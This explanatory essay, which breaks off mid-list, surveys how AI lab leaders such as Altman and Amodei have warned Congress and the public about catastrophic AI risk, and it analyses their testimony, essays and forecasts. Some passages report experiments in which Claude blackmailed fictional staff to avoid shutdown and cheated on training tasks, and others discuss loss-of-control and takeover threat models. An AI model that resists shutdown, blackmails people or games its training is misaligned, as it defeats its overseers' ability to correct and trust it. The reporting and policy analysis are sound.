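# Public statements on catastrophic AI risk by frontier lab leaders: testimony, white papers and long essays

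## Who speaks, to whom, and in what form

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are not on the Center's list, though two co-founders of Musk's company xAI are. Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 names on the day of release. The organisers had confirmed them by email or in person, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

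Companies do not usually talk this way about their products. Most industries resist even reasonable safety rules, as Senator Cory Booker had remarked at a hearing two weeks earlier, citing seatbelts. Here the lab leaders mentioned their own product in the same sentence as nuclear war and continued to build it.

The sentence gives no probability, date or explanation of how extinction would happen, and it proposes no law. Someone who wanted a worldwide ban and someone who wanted a research grant could both sign it in good conscience. The Center kept it short to make the worry easier to voice and to let people see how many others shared it. The signatures are good evidence that these executives would publicly acknowledge the possibility of extinction, but not of which rules they would accept.

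### What counts as catastrophic

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or the collapse of basic institutions. Existential risk is the subset that includes human extinction or a permanent loss of control. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), a study of international law, adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which also includes the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential. According to Druzin and colleagues, most experts who warn of existential risk believe that nobody can yet rule it out, but do not call it likely.

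Lab leaders usually have four dangers in mind. In biological misuse, someone uses an AI system to help make a pathogen. In cyber misuse, someone uses it to break into the computers that run power grids, hospitals or banks. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and people cannot correct or stop them, even if nobody meant any harm. Seizure of power means that a government, company or small group uses AI to gain power over everyone else that elections and courts can no longer take away.

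Biological misuse and seizure of power need different remedies. Testing a model's knowledge of pathogens before release helps guard against biological misuse but does almost nothing to prevent a coup. Seizure of power is also an awkward subject for the head of a lab to raise, because the lab itself is among those that might attempt it.

Many of the warnings concern systems more advanced than those on sale at the time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across all or most kinds of mental work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", by which he means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and can run as millions of copies.

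### The speakers

- Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.
- Dario Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and is its chief executive.
- Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, and still runs it.
- Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, fell out with it and later started a rival, xAI.
- Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive of Meta, the owner of Facebook.
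- Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, joined Microsoft in 2024 to lead its consumer AI work.
- Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, often speaks for the company in Congress.
- Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio run no AI company. Their research underlies the technology, and they have signed some of the same letters as the people who do.

### How testimony works

Witnesses normally testify before Congress by invitation. Members of a committee's majority party can suggest names, but the chair, who belongs to that party, makes the final choice, as the political scientists Ban, Park and You explain in *How Are Politicians Informed?* Since 1970 the rules have also let the minority call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. Most people who are invited are eager to accept. If someone is unwilling, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear.

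In August 2026, House Democrats wanted the heads of the largest AI companies to answer questions under oath about a run of security incidents. Members of the minority party can neither convene a hearing nor compel anyone to attend, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, so they wrote to the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to ask for hearings. They also sent OpenAI written questions, with a deadline they had no power to enforce.

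Senate rules generally require a witness to file a written statement at least a day before the hearing, and few committees limit its length, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the non-partisan Congressional Research Service. Committee staff often draft questions for the members. The witness usually gives only a short oral version of the statement, so a warning late in the written text may never come up at the hearing.

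Members then question the witnesses in timed turns. Several Senate committees allow each senator five minutes, and House rules guarantee every member five minutes with every witness, as the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* explains. At Altman's first hearing, on 16 May 2023, the rounds lasted seven minutes. That allows a handful of questions, and a long answer uses up the senator's time. Sometimes another witness presses for an answer. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that the psychologist Gary Marcus, a fellow witness, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, and the chairman then asked Altman to respond.

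After the hearing, members send the witness written questions, known as questions for the record, and the witness answers in writing. Four senators sent Altman such questions in 2023. Because a company's lawyers can review every word, the written answers are less spontaneous than the oral exchange and often more exact. The committee must normally post a transcript or recording of a public hearing online within 21 business days.

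The oath makes only a limited difference, because a federal statute, Section 1001 of Title 18, makes it a crime to lie to a congressional investigation or review with or without one. The maximum sentence is ordinarily five years, the same as for perjury, which does require an oath, according to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024). Most Senate committees rarely require an oath at hearings on legislation, but the Judiciary Committee does so by custom, and Altman took it there in 2023. He appears not to have taken one before the Commerce Committee in May 2025, since Lima-Strong's lightly edited *Transcript* (2025) goes straight from the chairman's introduction to his opening remarks.

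Prosecutors must prove that the witness meant to deceive, and either knew the statement was false or deliberately avoided finding out. The statement must also be material, which means capable of influencing the body that heard it, whether or not it did. Apart from administrative matters, *18 U.S. Code § 1001* applies in Congress only to "any investigation or review" under the authority of a committee or similar body. A defence lawyer could argue that a hearing to collect ideas for a bill is neither.

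These conditions apply much more readily to some statements than to others. In 2023 Altman told the senators, "We are not currently training what will be GPT-5". He was in a position to know whether that was true, and lying about it could have been a crime. Prosecuting someone for a forecast that AI might end civilisation would be nearly impossible, because the government would have to prove that the speaker did not believe it. The legal penalty therefore gives some assurance about what lab heads tell Congress of their companies' conduct, but very little about their warnings of catastrophe.

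### Essays, white papers, letters and filings

Lab leaders commonly make their case in four other ways. An essay appears under the leader's own name, often on a personal website. A white paper is a policy document in which a company describes a problem and the rules it would like. An open letter is a short text that one group writes and many people sign. A securities filing is a disclosure a company makes to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, for example before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed one in 2026.

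| Form | Who chooses the subject | Who can ask questions | What a false statement costs | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony | The committee chair | Committee members of both parties | Up to five years in prison, if deliberate and material | Legislators, their staff, reporters |
| Essay | The author | Nobody, unless the author agrees | Mostly reputation | The public, employees, rivals |
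| White paper | The company | Nobody, unless the company agrees | Mostly reputation; possibly prosecution if the company submits it to a federal agency | Officials and legislative staff |
| Open letter | Whoever drafts it | Nobody | Mostly reputation | Reporters and the public |
| Securities filing | Largely the law and the regulator | The regulator's staff, in writing | Investor lawsuits and fines; prison for deliberate fraud | Investors and their lawyers |

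Committees choose the subjects of their hearings, and that choice can affect what witnesses say. The subcommittee called its May 2023 hearing "Rules for Artificial Intelligence". The Commerce Committee called its 2025 hearing "Winning the AI Race", and its chairman, Ted Cruz, opened by saying that America had to beat China. An executive who talks less about catastrophe at the second hearing than at the first may have changed their mind, or may simply be answering a different question. Leaders choose the subjects of their own essays, so essays are a better guide than testimony to what they think most important. Testimony better shows what they will concede under pressure.

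An open letter is the hardest of these to interpret, because people can sign one without endorsing everything it says. In March 2023 Marcus signed a letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. By his count, about 27,000 people signed it. At the May hearing, Senator Josh Hawley needed several attempts to find out whether Marcus endorsed the pause. Marcus said that he took the letter "spiritually, not literally", and that he wanted to hold back release to the public at very large scale. He later added that he had signed to draw attention to the problem.

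A warning of catastrophe in a securities filing is weaker evidence of what executives believe than readers might expect, given the heavy penalties for misleading investors. Investors can sue a company for leaving out a serious risk, but they have little to sue over if it lists a danger that never arrives, so its lawyers tend to list everything. Disclosures about revenue, contracts and past incidents deserve more trust.

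The same text can also be both testimony and a company publication. OpenAI put Altman's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) on its own website. The posted text is his written testimony, so it doesn't include the exchanges from the hearing.

### Whom committees call, and why

Ban, Park and You assembled the largest dataset on this question, which covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. Government officials made up a quarter of them. Corporations supplied just under 9 percent, trade associations 6.5 percent, and universities and think tanks about 8.5 percent.

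Which witnesses a committee calls depends partly on how far it has got with legislation. Ban and colleagues found that when House committees held a hearing on a particular bill, they leaned towards unions, trade associations and membership groups, which can tell politicians who will be pleased and who will be angry. When they had no bill yet, they called more officials, researchers and corporations. Committees therefore hear more from companies while legislators are still working out what the problem is. The Senate held its 2023 hearings on AI at that stage.

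Party interest also affects who testifies. When different parties controlled the House and the presidency, the share of officials among witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points and the share of researchers rose by about two points. In their book *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban, Park and You also argue that close competition between the parties gives party leaders and interest groups opportunities to control what Congress hears.

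It is harder to determine what business witnesses contribute. The researchers took House transcripts from 1997 to 2016 and measured how much of each witness's vocabulary came from a list of words associated with analysis. Witnesses who were officials or researchers scored highest, above company witnesses. But the differences are small. In an average testimony of about 1,900 words, an official used about 32 more of the listed words than an ordinary citizen did. Counting these words also doesn't show whether a witness's analysis is sound.

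Congress also gave up some of its own means of checking. In 1995 a new Republican majority in the House closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised committees on science and new technology. The committees that had used it most then sent researchers at least 24 percent fewer invitations, so outside experts did not make up for the loss.

The dataset ends before the AI hearings began. Leach (2026) examines six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. She argues that industry dominated them and that senators adopted its view of AI as hugely beneficial, inevitable and a matter of national rivalry. She counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants but elsewhere reports 21 witnesses, so the industry share is either five-eighths or just under half.

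The claim about influence is also hard to establish from transcripts. One of Leach's examples is Senator Richard Blumenthal, who spoke of AI "curing cancer" at the second hearing without the caveat Altman had attached at the first. But Blumenthal had already mentioned cancer cures in his opening remarks at the first hearing, before any witness had spoken. He may still have picked up the idea from the industry. Both he and Booker said that day that they had already talked with Altman in private, and committees don't publish transcripts of private conversations.

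## The Senate hearings of 2023

Altman's first hearing was on 16 May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. The Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law had invited him, and thirteen senators attended, including some who were not on the subcommittee. The Express Tribune reported that he was due at a dinner for members of the House of Representatives the evening before. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, opened it by playing a statement that ChatGPT had written, read in a clone of his voice that software had made from his speeches.

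### What Altman feared and what he proposed

Blumenthal read out an old remark of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman responded by talking about employment, and stated his worst fear only after Marcus objected. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He thought this could happen in many ways, and added that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

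That answer could refer to anything from mass fraud to human extinction. Altman did not mention extinction at the hearing, though two weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which mentions it explicitly. A senator who relied on his spoken answers would have had little idea how severe he thought the harm could be.

Altman was much more specific about remedies. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, and to name two or three reforms. Altman proposed a new federal agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also proposed requiring developers to test each model before release for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and escaping onto other computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would then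 audit whether the model met the standards.

In his opening statement, Altman had said only that the government "might consider" licensing and testing. He was firmer under questioning. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, got him to agree that the agency should be able to put a company out of business.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models the law would cover. Altman said the easiest test was the amount of computation that goes into a model, although the threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He wanted lighter rules for start-ups, open-source developers and researchers working below the threshold. For international regulation, he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, and argued that US control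 over the supply of advanced chips would help the country set standards that others had to follow.

Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for systems on the way to AGI, not for what the models of 2023 could do. By that account, OpenAI would not have needed a licence for anything it was then selling. The offer therefore placed little burden on the company at the time, though the burden could have been large later if Congress had taken up the offer.

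### Marcus, Montgomery and the senators

Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who has founded AI companies, agreed that there should be an agency, but he thought AGI might be fifty years away and was more worried about the systems already on sale. He described a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. He wanted the agency to work like the Food and Drug Administration. Before releasing a product to 100 million people, a developer would have to argue that its benefits outweighed its harms, and outside scientists would review the argument. The agency would monitor products after release and could order a recall. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which rules serve the regulated companies by burdening small competitors with paperwork, without making anything safer.

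Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Under her proposal, the riskiest uses would get the strictest rules, companies would assess the effects of those uses, and people would always know when they were dealing with a machine. She thought existing regulators could do most of this. Senator Lindsey Graham told her he could not understand how anyone could think so. Under pressure, she conceded that some tools might need a licence, and she later told Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine the need for a dedicated monitoring agency.

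Hirono found the weak point in IBM's plan to regulate AI by its intended uses. The same general-purpose model can write a joke or help commit election fraud, so a regulator who looks only at intended uses will miss a lot. But Montgomery was right that much existing law already applies to AI. A bank that discriminates in lending is liable whether a clerk or a program made the decision.

The senators were unusually warm. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, called the hearing historic and said he could not recall large companies coming to "plead with us to regulate them". Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules himself, and Altman replied, "I love my current job." Booker called Altman "a bit of a unicorn". Even Marcus, his sharpest critic in the room, vouched for his sincerity.

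Some of the senators' goodwill came from regret about social media. Many of them brought up Congress's failure to regulate it, and the AI industry appeared to be asking them not to repeat the mistake. But they did not agree on a law. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that agencies usually end up under the control of the companies they supervise. He preferred to let injured people sue, to which Altman answered, "Can't people sue us?" Blumenthal warned that the companies would outmaneuver any agency that lacked money and scientists. Fortune (2023) reported the same day that there was no immediate sign of sweeping new rules from Congress.

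### Amodei's three horizons

Amodei testified on 25 July beside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Only five senators attended. Four days earlier, the White House had announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. Hawley was cooler towards Amodei than he had been towards Altman, and spent much of his first round of questions on Google's stake in Anthropic, which press reports put at about $300 million and at least 10 percent of the company.

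Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted the dangers of AI by how soon they would arrive:

- Short-term risks were already present or about to be. They included bias, invasions of privacy, false information and propaganda.
- Medium-term risks would come in two to three years, as systems became good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse them for destruction on a large scale.
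- Long-term risks would come from systems that act on their own. At the extreme, such a system might threaten humanity as a whole.

His written testimony gave no date for the long-term risks. Under questioning, he said that truly autonomous models were more than two to three years away but "might not be a whole lot more than that". He admitted these risks could sound like science fiction, and thought Congress could best approach them indirectly, by practising on nearer-term risks.

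Amodei based the timetable on growth in the power of AI systems, which he measured roughly by multiplying the number of chips used to train a system, the speed of the chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these rates multiply a system's power by about 6 to 20 a year, or by 30 to 8,000 over two to three years. The argument doesn't show how much of that growth would turn into any particular skill, such as knowing how to make a pathogen.

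Amodei asked Congress for three things. The first was to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines to the trained models on company servers, which spies or criminals might steal. The second was a testing and auditing regime that would require new models to pass safety tests before release, some run by third parties and government security experts. The third was money for the science of measurement, because nobody yet knew how to find all of a model's bad behaviours without first releasing it widely. He proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, oversee the work.

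Amodei's second request was for a form of pre-release approval, which Altman had also requested. Amodei did not much care whether a new or existing agency ran it, as long as it happened fast. He also conceded in writing, but not in his spoken summary, that strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that this might be necessary.

Bengio and Russell, neither of whom ran an AI company, went further. Bengio wanted governments and companies to invest as much in safety as the world was spending on making AI more capable. He also proposed a network of secure laboratories, under several allied governments, to develop defences against "rogue" AI. He told the senators that good regulation might cut the chance of such a system appearing by a factor of 100, but did not explain the calculation to them.

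Russell proposed compulsory recalls for AI systems that broke into other computers, copied themselves or helped terrorists build biological weapons. The maker would have to withdraw the system until it could show that the system would never do so again. Russell estimated that AGI start-ups were attracting roughly $10 billion a month, about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, and argued that no public agency could match the industry's research. But a company that might be forced off the market would have a strong reason to spend its own money on understanding its systems. Amodei agreed that regulators would need recalls as well as tests, since some tests would turn out to be wrong.

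### The biological forecast

Amodei's testimony focused mostly on whether AI could help someone misuse biology, which Anthropic had studied for six months with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, and the difficulty of getting it helps protect the public. The researchers found that the models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably".

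Amodei then extrapolated from the study, writing that there was "a substantial risk" that in two to three years AI systems would be able to fill in all the missing pieces if developers did not put appropriate guardrails in place. This could greatly increase the number of people with the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack. He did not give scores, the number of participants or a comparison with people working without AI. He had an obvious reason to withhold detail about weapons, and he offered senators private briefings, but the public had no way to check the study.

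The forecast became less careful as the afternoon went on. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript shows that Amodei's opening remarks kept "substantial risk" but dropped the condition about guardrails. Near the end he told senators to think of 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024", and said that without restraints "we're going to have a really bad time". Blumenthal conflated the biological danger Amodei had described, which involved people misusing a tool, with superhuman AI that might create a pandemic virus on its own initiative.

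When testing the forecast, it helps to separate the models' abilities from actual harm. Amodei said there would be a substantial risk, by some point between July 2025 and July 2026, of models supplying every missing piece of knowledge. More people would then be able to attack, but he never predicted that anyone would.

He was at least roughly right about the direction and timing of AI's abilities. In April 2025 the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and its collaborators published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44 percent correctly, while expert virologists scored about 22 percent on questions chosen to suit their specialities. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic scientific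 training make such a weapon. Two months later OpenAI, also as a precaution, put its ChatGPT agent in its own "high" category for biological risk, but said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

Anthropic's decision is weak confirmation by itself, since the company was judging its own chief executive's forecast. OpenAI's decision is stronger evidence, because a rival had no interest in proving Amodei right. But both companies said only that they could not rule out the danger, which does not show that a model can fill in everything.

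The best evidence against the strong reading is a laboratory study by the research group Active Site. In the summer of 2025, the group randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models or the internet alone on tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. Active Site published the results in February 2026. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with nearly 7 percent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences were not statistically significant.

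Both sets of results can be true. A model may answer virology questions better than a virologist does, while a beginner using it still contaminates the sample. The trial also had so few successes that it could easily have missed a modest benefit, and it used models from mid-2025, the start of the period Amodei's warning covered. Models available a year later were considerably stronger. It is fair to conclude that the warning of a substantial risk held up, though nobody has publicly shown that AI can guide a novice through the whole process.

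As of December 2026, no mass-casualty biological attack carried out with AI's help is publicly known. This does little to refute Amodei, because his forecast was conditional on missing guardrails and the leading American labs did install some. It also doesn't show that the guardrails prevented an attack, because such attacks were extremely rare before AI and few people attempt them. Amodei said safeguards would be weakest for models that anyone can download. A company can monitor use and cut off abusers when it runs a model on its own servers, but not once it has released the model for download. Biological weapons were still a concern in June 2026, when they were the subject of a joint letter.

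### What Congress did next

The first bill to come out of the hearings was the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in June 2023. It would have denied AI companies the legal shield that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Hawley tried to pass it by unanimous consent that December, but Senator Ted Cruz objected.

In July Blumenthal told the second panel he was convinced that a regulatory agency was needed, and on 8 September he and Hawley published a one-page framework for a law. It would require companies to get a licence from an independent oversight body to develop advanced general-purpose models or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licensees would have to test models before release and report incidents. Injured people could sue, as Hawley had wanted, and conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff were meant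 to prevent regulatory capture.

The senators' framework adopted Altman's idea of licensing but gave GPT-4, which his company was selling, as an example of a model that would need a licence. Altman had wanted to leave the models of that time outside the scheme.

Four days later the Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing titled "Legislating on Artificial Intelligence". The witnesses were Brad Smith of Microsoft, William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, as Gabby Miller of Tech Policy Press reported. The next day, 13 September, the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held the first of nine "AI Insight Forums", which ran until December.

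The forums took place behind closed doors. Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg all attended the first one, where Schumer asked the guests whether government should have a role in regulating AI. He reported afterwards that they had all raised their hands. That was easy to agree with, and agreement on an agency, a licence or a compulsory test would have meant much more. Without a public transcript, nobody outside could check what each executive had said about those proposals. Hawley complained that the Senate was taking advice from the biggest technology companies in private.

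Schumer and three colleagues published the result, a roadmap for AI policy, in May 2024. Its main recommendation was to raise federal spending on non-military AI research to at least $32 billion a year. It was much more tentative about regulating developers, the question that had dominated the 2023 hearings. The four senators asked committees to work out when the law should require developers to have models evaluated before release, and left them to draft any such law. They did not propose a licensing agency.

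When Altman next testified, in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered rules must not slow down American AI, according to Fortune (2025). As of December 2026, Congress has passed no law requiring a frontier lab to obtain a licence or pass a safety test before releasing a model.

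## Dario Amodei's essays and the case for binding rules

Since his Senate appearance in 2023, Amodei has made his case mostly in long essays on his personal website. His requests to government have changed. In 2023 he asked for mandatory safety tests. By 2025 he was asking mainly for disclosure, and in June 2026 he asked for the government to have the power to keep dangerous models off the market.

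### Benefits first

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is almost entirely about what could go right. He suggested that powerful AI might fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five or ten, and also discussed mental health, poverty, peace, and work and meaning. Until then he had mostly talked about risks, because he thought markets would deliver the benefits anyway, while the risks depended on what people did about them. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he explained that he had wanted to give people something inspiring to fight for, which he thought both AI's enthusiasts and its safety advocates had failed to do.

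AI's potential benefits are also part of Amodei's argument about risk. If AI could cure most diseases within a decade, each year of delay would lead to deaths it could have prevented, and a ban would be hard to defend. Readers who expect much less from AI should see much less harm in a halt than Amodei does.

In April 2025 Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, about the study of what happens inside a model. Developers train models rather than design them line by line, so they often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. Amodei wanted something like a brain scan for AI that could reliably find most problems by 2027, but he worried that powerful AI would arrive first. He asked companies to spend more on the research and governments to impose light disclosure rules. He also wanted limits on chip exports to China, so that democracies would be far enough ahead to take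 time for safety work.

Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, made much the same argument to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party on 25 June 2025. He told members that Anthropic expected extremely powerful systems and truly transformative technology by the end of 2026, about 18 months away. He asked for tighter chip controls and more federal capacity to test models. He also tailored the warning to his audience by presenting safety as a condition of winning the race. He argued that if a system occasionally tried to blackmail people, nobody would want it to design its own successor.

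His timing has held up well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI.

### The country of geniuses

*The Adolescence of Technology* runs to about 20,000 words. At its centre is a thought experiment. Around 2027 a country of 50 million people appears somewhere in the world. Each of them is far more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman, and they think and act ten times as fast as everyone else. Amodei asked what a national security adviser should worry about, and gave five answers:

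- **Autonomy.** The geniuses may have aims of their own and the means to impose them on everyone else. This is loss of control.
- **Misuse for destruction.** If they work for anyone who hires them, terrorists can hire them too.
- **Misuse for seizing power.** A dictator or a company might control the whole country and use it to dominate the world.
- **Economic disruption.** Even peaceful geniuses could put huge numbers of people out of work and concentrate wealth. Amodei repeated his 2025 forecast that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.
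- **Indirect effects.** A century of progress in a decade could go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee, such as attempts to raise human intelligence that leave people unstable.

Amodei's argument about destruction is that few people today have both the skill and the wish to kill on a large scale. Someone who can make a pandemic virus is probably a trained biologist with a career to lose, and such people rarely want to murder strangers. Those who do usually lack the training. An AI tutor that walked a beginner through the work over several weeks would remove that protection.

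Amodei wrote that, by Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025, models might already be helping substantially in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". Active Site's trial with novices found no sign of a gain that large on the full sequence of tasks.

Amodei also raised an objection he thought stronger than the usual ones, that few killers would choose a method that takes months, might infect them and is hard to aim at particular people. He said he would bet against an attack happening as soon as it became possible. But he thought the risk of a major attack was serious over several years and millions of people.

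Amodei worried most about the Chinese Communist Party using AI to seize power, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies. He admitted that including the companies was awkward for him. Ranking them last is odd because they have, by his own account, the models, the expertise and daily contact with millions of users, while most of the countries he ranked third have no frontier developer. He suggested that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or use their products for propaganda.

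The thought experiment is in one way more cautious than it needs to be. Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read writer on AI who is more pessimistic than Amodei, pointed out in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that such a country would quickly build better AI, so asking how it would behave over several years at a fixed level of ability is mostly the wrong question. Amodei knew about this feedback, and said earlier in his own essay that AI might be only a year or two from building its successors without human help. But he assessed the five dangers largely as if the geniuses would not become more capable.

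### Misalignment as a risk, not a certainty

Amodei set three rules for discussing the dangers. The first was to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant believing that disaster is inevitable, or thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. The second was to acknowledge uncertainty, since AI may progress more slowly than he expects and some of the dangers may never appear. The third was to intervene as "surgically" as possible, because regulations often backfire and coerce people who do not believe in the risks and may turn out to be right.

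Amodei placed himself between two camps on loss of control of AI. He disputed one camp's view that AI systems do what people train them to do and so would not rebel, saying that developers have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat.

The other camp thinks disaster is close to certain. It usually argues that a model trained on a great variety of tasks will learn to seek power in general, because gaining power helps with nearly all of them, and will then seek it in the real world at people's expense. Amodei replied that supporters of this view mistake a vague conceptual argument for proof. Researchers have repeatedly failed to predict how models will generalise from their training. He also said that the argument assumes a model with one narrow goal, whereas real models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text.

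Amodei's own argument requires fewer assumptions. He argues that models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, that some of these behaviours will be persistent, coherent and destructive, and that the possible damage grows as models become more capable. For example, a model might pick up the idea of rebellion from science fiction, or decide that people deserve to die for how they treat animals. He concluded that misalignment is neither inevitable nor even probable from first principles, but that it has "a measurable probability of happening", which nobody has yet measured.

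Some of Amodei's evidence comes from staged experiments. When researchers told Claude they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch. Critics call these experiments entrapment. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers will notice only afterwards.

Amodei's best example comes from real training environments, where researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and then began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude that cheating would help them understand the environments, and that it should cheat whenever it could. Few people would have predicted either the problem or the solution, so this example supports Amodei's claim about unpredictability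 better than the blackmail example does.

Mowshowitz called Amodei's account of the pessimists a straw man. Quoting Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of their argument, he said it does not require a model with a single goal, because a superintelligence that wants a hundred things has as much use for power as one that wants only paperclips. He also thought "autonomy risks" was far too polite a name for AI taking over and everyone dying. He blamed the political backlash against safety mainly on a coordinated effort by economic interests, whereas Amodei had blamed sensationalism among people worried about AI.

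Mowshowitz is right that the pessimists' argument does not depend on a model having a single goal. But showing that power would be useful to a model does not show that training will produce a model that seizes it, which is the step Amodei doubts most. Mowshowitz expects the humanlike quirks to fade as models become more capable, but that is also a prediction about systems nobody has yet studied.

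Mowshowitz quotes another critic, Harlan Stewart, whose complaint is harder to answer. Stewart said that Amodei had reversed the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic's position was that it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence that it was not. In 2026 Amodei wanted stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" before he would support much more significant action.

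The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because the first was about how Anthropic should behave and the second was mostly about what governments should impose on everyone. Amodei makes this distinction himself. He thinks a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to accept significant costs, but he wants more evidence before forcing costs on others. Still, the public faces the same danger in both cases.

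### What the 25 percent measures

Amodei has given numerical estimates of catastrophic risk more than once. In autumn 2023, he said on a podcast with the investor Logan Bartlett that there was a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of human civilisation. His estimate included people misusing AI, countries coming into conflict over it, and models going wrong by themselves.

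Amodei gave his better-known estimate on 17 September 2025, when Jim VandeHei of Axios asked him at a conference in Washington for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI leads to disaster, specifically the destruction of humanity. Amodei said he hated the term. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports his answer as "There's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly", with a "75% chance that things go really, really well".

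Amodei's figure covers any outcome in which things go really badly, not only extinction. A lasting worldwide dictatorship would surely count, and so would an engineered pandemic that most people survived. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed the figure beside Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, which is for human extinction. The two numbers measure different things, so readers can't tell from them which man is more worried.

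Amodei's estimate also has no end date and no published calculation. The two figures add up to 100 percent, so they don't allow for a mixed future. That is strange, because he expects AI both to cure diseases and to put a great many people out of work. The 25 percent is best read as a rough statement of how worried he is.

By November 2026, Amodei was objecting to the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do (Amodei, 2026). On that view, the 25 percent figure was partly a guess about how responsibly people would behave. It is still a very high number, and no aviation regulator would certify an airliner with a one in four chance of disaster.

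### The argument for binding rules

Amodei's case for regulation, as he made it in the first half of 2026, comes down to six steps:

1. AI will probably be better than people at almost everything within a few years.
2. Such systems could kill millions of people or take power from everyone else, through misuse or loss of control.
3. Developers can't yet reliably prevent this, or rely on tests before release to reveal the danger.
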